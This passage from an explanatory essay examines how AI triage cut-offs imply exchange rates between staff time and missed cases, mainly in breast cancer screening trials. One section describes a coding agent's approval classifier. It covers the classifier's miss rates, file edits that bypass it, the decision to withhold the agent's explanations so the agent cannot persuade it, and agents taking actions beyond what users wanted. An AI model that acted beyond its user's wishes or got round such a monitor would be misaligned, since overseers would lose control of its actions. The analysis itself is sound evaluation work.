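Whether a hospital fixes the cut-off score or the share of cases accepted also matters. When Bao and colleagues withheld the patients' histories, their agent's overall accuracy fell from 86.5% to 59.4%. With the cut-off still at 0.70, the agent accepted only 35% of cases, and 97.5% of those were right. In the liver test without scan reports, Qiu and colleagues still accepted the top half of cases, and accuracy among them fell to 84.6%. The agents and patients differed, but the contrast illustrates how fixing the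 share can force a hospital to accept weaker cases when the evidence gets worse.

### Which actions of a coding agent need approval

All of the clinical results come from past records, but approval systems for coding agents are already in routine use. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files on the user's computer. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

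In auto mode, simple rules allow most actions, such as reading files or editing those in the user's project. A separate AI classifier decides on the rest, such as changes to files outside the project. Its first stage is a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about it and makes the final decision. The developer tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its own employees and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

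| | Harmless actions blocked | Risky actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If one action in 1,000 is risky, then over 10,000 actions the second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks and lets through about one more risky action. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous requests, found a higher miss rate, partly because some file edits bypass the classifier.

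After a block, the agent receives the reason and tries another way. A person takes over approvals only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so the rate of needless prompts is lower than the 0.4% rate of needless blocks. Because a false alarm usually leads to a retry rather than taking up a person's time, the cost-based rule would support blocking more readily than if a person had to review every block.

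Anthropic gave the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands but withheld the agent's explanations, so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve something. When the developers included the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the classifier did worse on the risky actions. This supports scoring an action separately from the AI's own account of it, although the test added both at once, so the command results may have contributed to the decline.

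Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

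The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. An AI model graded the harm, and the percentages do not apply to unflagged sessions.

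Testers in the experiment also became less careful as requests accumulated, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the formula c/(dL), d is the chance that a reviewer recognises an error, so this fall more than triples the cut-off. Asking about every small risk can therefore make each check less useful. But fewer requests alone would not make manual approval reliable, because testers caught so few dangerous commands even at the start.

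## What a chosen cut-off reveals about the value of time and errors

Few institutions state how many reviews they would do to find one more true case. Their cut-offs offer a clue, because people could have read the cases below the cut-off and did not. Economists infer what people value from what they choose, and call this revealed preference. In triage, this gives an implied exchange rate between reviews and additional true cases found.

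### Reading the bands on either side

The calculation has two steps:

1. Take the lowest-scoring band that people review, and divide the reviews by the true cases found. The institution accepts this cost, so a found case must be worth at least this many reviews to it.
2. Do the same for the highest-scoring band that nobody reviews. The institution turns down this cost, so a found case must be worth less.

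In the ten-band example, band 8 takes 400 reviews per positive and band 7 takes 667. An organisation that reviews band 8 but not band 7 values finding a case at at least 400 reviews but fewer than 667. This assumes that reviewers catch every case. If they catch nine in ten, the limits rise to 444 and 741.

Only the cases near the cut-off show how many reviews the institution would accept to find one more positive. An average over all the reviewed cases would be misleading. Bands 8 to 10 together take only 53 reviews per positive, but most of those positives are in band 10, which nobody would consider leaving unread. Narrower bands bring the two limits closer together, but they contain fewer true cases, so chance affects the estimates more.

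### The price of reading low scores

In the MASAI trial, one radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 7. Lång and colleagues calculate that this took about 5,000 readings for each cancer found, compared with 212 for scores 8 and 9. They assume a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, so 5,000 readings take 100 hours. The estimate of 5,000 is based on only six cancers, so the true number could plausibly be from about 2,300 to 14,000 readings per cancer.

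Copenhagen's low-risk group took about 3,800 readings per cancer. Recalls add to this workload. Vejborg equates one diagnostic work-up, which includes a clinical examination, ultrasound and sometimes a needle biopsy, with 30 to 50 single readings. The last column below uses this estimate for all three programmes, although work-ups in Sweden and Germany may take more or less time.

| Low-scoring examinations | Readings | Recalls | Cancers found | Readings per cancer | With recalls included |
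|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, scores 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | 5,100 | 6,400–7,200 |
| Copenhagen, low risk | 53,438 | 215 | 14 | 3,800 | 4,300–4,600 |
| PRAIM, tagged normal, AI group | 309,782 | 1,905 | 20 | 15,500 | 18,300–20,300 |

The German figure is the highest partly because two radiologists read each examination. The difference is smaller when measured in hours. At the 39 seconds per reading that Eisemann and colleagues measured, the German figure comes to about 170 hours per cancer.

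A programme that adopted the process from the Spanish AITIC trial would have nobody read the low-scoring examinations. If those examinations contained as many cancers as in Sweden, the programme would be valuing a found cancer at less than about 5,000 readings, whereas one that copied MASAI would be valuing it at more.

A programme can choose which ranges of scores to keep reading. In the Norwegian archive, double reading took about 7,200 readings per cancer found for scores 1 to 5 and 3,100 for scores 6 and 7. A programme willing to do up to 5,000 readings to find one cancer would stop reading the first group and keep reading the second. An average across scores 1 to 7 would hide this difference between the groups.

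### Why these totals do not price a second reading

MASAI and Copenhagen both dropped the second reading for low scores. The totals above include only the cancers one reader found, so they do not show how many more a second reader would have found.

The single reader in MASAI found six cancers among screens scored 1 to 7, a count that fits different assumptions about how many were missed. Suppose a second reader would have found half of the detectable cancers the first reader missed. If the first reader found nine in ten of the detectable cancers, a second reading would have taken about 91,000 readings per extra cancer. If the first reader found only half, it would have taken about 10,000.

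The missing number has to come from programmes where two people read the same low-scoring examinations. In the French study by Mesurolle and colleagues, second readers appear to have read about 42,600 low-risk mammograms to find one cancer. MASAI's control group could provide another estimate once researchers run the software on its images, if the records show which cancers only the second reader flagged. But second readers in that group could see the first reader's assessment, so their readings were not independent.

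### Trial margins as statements of value

Researchers also reveal something about how they value time and errors when they decide how much worse a new process may be. In MASAI, Lång and colleagues considered reading workload when they set a margin of 20% more interval cancers, or about 0.35 more per 1,000 women. The AI process saved about 920 readings per 1,000 women, or about 2,600 for each extra interval cancer the margin allowed.

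That is hard to reconcile with doing 5,000 readings to find one cancer among the low scores. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so one would expect the researchers to accept more work to avoid them, not less.

The 20% margin limits the upper end of the confidence interval, not the expected result. Given the number of interval cancers in the trial, the AI process could pass only if its observed interval cancer rate was about 10% lower than the control group's. Halving the margin to 10% would have required nearly four times as many women, so the choice of 20% may reflect the size of trial the researchers could run as well as the harm they would tolerate.

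The trial's safety limit is a misleading guide to how much reading time a found cancer is worth. The researchers could stop the trial if detection fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, when they expected 5 with double reading. Treated as an exchange rate, this limit would imply that finding one cancer is worth only 460 readings. But the limit was there to trigger an emergency stop, and nobody proposed running a programme at that level.

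In PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues accepted detection up to 10% lower and recall up to 10% higher than in the control group. Radiologists still read every examination, so accepting this margin did not save any readings. Per 1,000 women, 10% is about 0.6 cancers but 3.8 recalls. Treating the two losses as equally tolerable would make one cancer worth about seven recalls, far fewer than radiologists' own decisions suggest.

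### What radiologists' decisions imply

Radiologists choose a cut-off of their own whenever they decide how suspicious a mammogram must look before they recall a woman. In *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013) used this to estimate relative utility, which is the benefit of detecting a cancer divided by the benefit of correctly clearing a healthy woman. The earlier slope formula, with the slope s taken from the radiologists' own ROC curve and π as the prevalence, gives

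relative utility = (1 − π) / (πs).

American trial data and a prevalence of 0.59% imply that the radiologists acted as though missing a cancer were 162 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. The slope was close to 1, so Youden's index happens to suit this task at this prevalence.

The method assumes that radiologists already work at the best point on their curve, so it can't show whether they recall too many women or too few. The estimate also ranged from 66 to 227, depending on choices such as how long the researchers followed the women and how they fitted the curve.

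Fan and colleagues apply the same idea to AI that removes mammograms from the reading list. For European double reading, they estimated a relative utility of 111 from older Dutch data. They then scored each cut-off in the Norwegian simulation as

cancers found − recalls / 112.

The divisor is 112 rather than 111 because recalls include the women who do have cancer. The score includes avoided recalls as a benefit but leaves out reading time, which the last two columns of the table below add. Fan and colleagues describe the cut-offs as leaving 30%, 50% and 70% of mammograms unread, but their detection rates match the Norwegian counts for 50%, 70% and 90%, so the table uses the latter.

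| Mammograms left unread | Score per 1,000 women | Readings saved per 1,000 women | Extra readings saved per cancer-equivalent lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.83 | 0 | – |
| 50% | 5.74 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 70% | 5.66 | 1,400 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 5.21 | 1,800 | 900 |

Leaving 70% unread is the best of these options for a programme that values a found cancer at between about 900 and 5,000 readings. If it values one at more than 5,000, it should also read scores 6 and 7, and above 11,000 it should read everything.

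Vejborg's equivalence converts the estimate of 111 to this scale. If the only harm of a false recall is the radiologist time it takes, equal to 30 to 50 readings, a found cancer is worth about 3,300 to 5,600 readings. Copenhagen's 14 low-risk cancers, minus the 201 false recalls, would then be worth between 41,000 and 68,000 readings. The radiologists did 53,438 readings, so reading the low-scoring mammograms was close to break-even. Including the women's anxiety in the harm of a false recall would raise the value of a cancer in readings and favour keeping the reader.

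### A much lower figure from the Netherlands

Newer Dutch data imply a different rate. Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) asked 21 radiologists to rate their suspicion during normal screening work for *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*. They combined 40,829 ratings with later cancer diagnoses to estimate what would happen if each radiologist recommended recall more or less often than the current 2.26%.

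| Change in recall recommendations per 1,000 readings | Change in cancers detected per 1,000 | Recommendations per cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 fewer | −0.65 | 15 |
| 5 fewer | −0.27 | 19 |
| 5 more | +0.14 | 36 |
| 10 more | +0.29 | 34 |

The two middle rows work like the bands on either side of a cut-off. The radiologists make the last five recommendations, at a rate of 19 per cancer found, but not the next five, at a rate of 36. They therefore act as though finding one cancer were worth between 19 and 36 recommendations, well below 111 or 162.

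Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that the current recall rate seems to optimise the trade-off, because the curve bends sharply near that point. But the bend only shows where extra recalls start to find fewer cancers. Someone who thought finding a cancer was worth 162 false alarms would want ten more recommendations per 1,000 readings, because these would find 0.29 more cancers, worth 47 false alarms to that person, and add only about ten. Van der Waal and colleagues call the right range for recall a matter of policy.

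Policy may also explain the low figure. The Dutch programme has a recall target of less than 2.5%, so the radiologists may be keeping to the target rather than acting on their own view of what finding a cancer is worth.

### Skill can look like a difference in values

Two people with the same values may still choose different cut-offs if one is better at the task. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied this using 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Which radiologist read an X-ray depended largely on who was available, so the researchers could compare radiologists who had similar patients.

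A radiologist near the bottom of the range diagnosed pneumonia in 8.9% of patients and one near the top in 12.3%. Those who diagnosed more also missed more cases, so they must have differed in skill as well as caution, because greater caution alone would have led them to miss fewer. A radiologist who finds it hard to tell sick patients from healthy ones has good reason to diagnose more freely, because a missed pneumonia is worse than an unnecessary course of antibiotics.

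After allowing for skill, the researchers estimated that radiologists treated a missed pneumonia as 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. Most radiologists were close to this figure, ranging from 5.6 at the 10th percentile to 7.9 at the 90th. Skill explained 39% of the variation in their decisions. These estimates rely on a statistical model, because it is often impossible to tell whether a patient had pneumonia once they have taken antibiotics.

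The same problem affects AI triage. Suppose two hospitals both stop reviewing at the score where one case in 400 is positive, but reviewers at the first hospital catch nine in ten of the positives they review and reviewers at the second catch half. At that score, the second hospital needs almost twice as many reviews for each case it finds.

### What patients and the public prefer

Researchers can ask people about their values directly, usually through a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between invented options and researchers work out how much weight they give each feature. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* used this method for bowel cancer screening by CT scan. On average, patients and professionals would accept 2,250 extra false positives to find one more cancer, but only six to find one more polyp. The paper compares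 this with an earlier study in which women would accept 500 false-positive mammograms to find one more breast cancer.

These figures are several times those inferred from radiologists. A programme that accepts 500 false positives per cancer should recall any woman whose remaining risk is above 0.2%. Among Swedish women screened with AI, about 0.16% had an interval cancer, so the programme would have to recall many women whose mammograms looked normal. A ratio that sounds reasonable for one patient can produce an unworkable number of recalls across a whole population, and probably few respondents had that in mind.

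In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) asked 802 Australians eligible for screening about the use of AI. One option was triage, in which specialists examine all mammograms except those the AI classes as very low risk. The table shows how much sooner people would have to receive their screening results to accept each arrangement instead of two specialists with access to AI results.

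| Role of AI | Days sooner |
|---|---|
| Replaces one specialist | 10 |
| Triage | 21 |
| Reads alone | 39 |

Australian women currently wait about 14 days for results, so even eliminating the wait would not make triage acceptable on average. But 40% of respondents cared most about accuracy and had no clear objection to triage. Another 42% strongly disliked it, and the remaining 18% opposed every reduction in the role of specialists.

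The survey does not give an exchange rate between readings and missed cancers, because it asked about AI's role and accuracy rather than the number of cancers in unread mammograms. Pearce and colleagues do use it to predict that replacing one reader with AI would reduce attendance by 5.3% among women who had been screened before, an effect the cut-off formula leaves out. If screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that is about 0.3 fewer cancers found per 1,000, slightly more than the loss in the Norwegian simulation from leaving 70% of mammograms unread. However, people do not always do what they say in surveys, and trials of AI in screening have had low dropout rates.

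### Other reasons for the same cut-off

A cut-off implies an exchange rate between staff time and missed cases. That rate reveals an institution's values only if the institution was free to choose the cut-off and knew how much work and how many missed cases to expect. Often at least one of these conditions is not met.

A staff limit makes a found case look less valuable than the institution thinks it is. Suppose the ten-band organisation values a found case at 500 reviews but has time for only 20,000 reviews. It reviews bands 9 and 10, and an outsider concludes that it values a found case at between 167 and 400 reviews, but that range reflects the shadow price of reviewers' time.

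**Legal caution** has the opposite effect. If the law required the same organisation to review every case, the outsider would see it do 10,000 reviews to find the single positive in band 1. Legal requirements may also explain why radiologists read low-scoring mammograms. Lång and colleagues describe leaving the recall decision to radiologists as a practical way to meet medicolegal requirements, since the legal position of AI reading alone is uncertain. In German screening, a binding national guideline requires two readers, so the radiologists in PRAIM did not choose to do 15,500 readings per cancer.

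A vendor's default cut-off may not reflect the institution's judgement at all. PRAIM's target of tagging 60% of examinations as normal, for example, is a round number that describes workload. A hospital that keeps the same cut-off after a software update has changed the scores is acting out of habit rather than preference.

Perhaps the most common problem is that people choose a cut-off **without knowing the counts**. The MASAI researchers chose single reading for scores 1 to 7 before anyone knew that it would find six cancers, so they can't have decided that finding one cancer was worth 5,000 readings. Copenhagen's current practice is better evidence, because Vejborg's 2026 slides report the 14 cancers and still show a radiologist reading every low-risk examination. But the programme aims to keep quality indicators stable, which only limits how much quality may fall and doesn't require anyone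 to decide what finding a cancer is worth.

Readings also have benefits other than finding cancers. If a programme keeps a reader partly to act on reported symptoms, as in MASAI, dividing the number of readings by the number of cancers found overstates how many readings it is willing to do to find each cancer.

Changes over time can help separate these explanations. If a hospital lowers its cut-off as soon as it hires more radiologists, staffing was the constraint. If it stops reading low-scoring scans when the law changes, the law was the constraint. If neither change affects the cut-off and managers have seen the counts, the cut-off is more likely to reflect what they value.

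### Who chooses and who bears the misses

Developers set PRAIM's cut-offs, researchers set MASAI's, and a regional programme set Copenhagen's. None of them published how many readings they considered a detected cancer to be worth. Lång and colleagues write that the willingness to pay for a lower workload is still undetermined. Eisemann and colleagues want the risks and benefits assessed first, and then guidelines or a similar process to define when AI may replace double reading.

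Missed cases harm women whose cancers score below the cut-off, and who benefits depends on how radiologists use the time saved. By Vejborg's equivalence, the 5,000 readings that found one cancer in Sweden take as long as 100 to 167 diagnostic work-ups. If recalled women wait weeks for further tests, moving radiologists to that work would help other patients, some of whom have cancer. If there is no queue, the health service saves money instead, and the case for accepting a missed cancer is weaker.

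The people who set cut-offs also see workload more readily than missed cases. A programme manager sees an overloaded reading list every day, but a cancer on an image that nobody read may be found two years later in another department. This could push cut-offs up even if managers care as much about missed cancers as patients do. Fear of blame for a single well-publicised miss could push cut-offs down.

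### What publishing the exchange rate would change

The Dutch breast screening programme shows that a published trade-off can change policy. A 2005 study by Otten and colleagues plotted how many cancers radiologists would detect at different recall rates. The Dutch recall rate was then about 1%. The programme then adopted a target of 2%, with a predicted detection rate of 4.52 cancers per 1,000 screens, according to *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening*. By 2011, recall had reached 2.14% and detection was 6.3 per 1,000, about 40% higher than predicted. The paper suggests that the original study's laboratory setting may explain the difference. Predicted detection rates therefore need updating with results from routine screening.

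A programme that uses AI for triage could publish the numbers of readings, recalls and cancers in the score bands on either side of its cut-off, along with who chose the cut-off and why. For Copenhagen, these figures would show that finding one cancer among low-risk examinations takes about 3,800 readings and leads to 14 recalls of healthy women. The estimate is based on only 14 cancers, so the plausible range is about 2,300 to 7,000 readings per cancer.

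Such figures would let people challenge the decision. A patient group could argue that finding one more cancer justifies 3,800 readings, and a radiologist could reply that the same hours would shorten the wait for biopsies. The programme could also compare its own decisions. If it reads 3,800 low-scoring cases for each cancer found but skips second readings that would find one cancer per 1,000, it could find more cancers with the same staff by shifting their time to the second readings.

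Published numbers would need an explanation. In the Australian survey, only 16% of respondents knew how many screened women are recalled and how many of those recalled have cancer, and only 19% knew how often cancer appears after a clear result. People without that background may see any missed cancer as negligence. A health service might then keep having staff read every mammogram to avoid criticism, even where their time would do more good elsewhere.

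Because the public is divided, a programme might also let women ask for a human reading whatever their score. Each woman could then weigh the small risk of a missed cancer for herself, which a single cut-off does not allow. If the 60% of Australian respondents who were averse to AI or concerned about it all asked for a human reading, the programme would still save about 40% of the time it had hoped to save on low-scoring scans.
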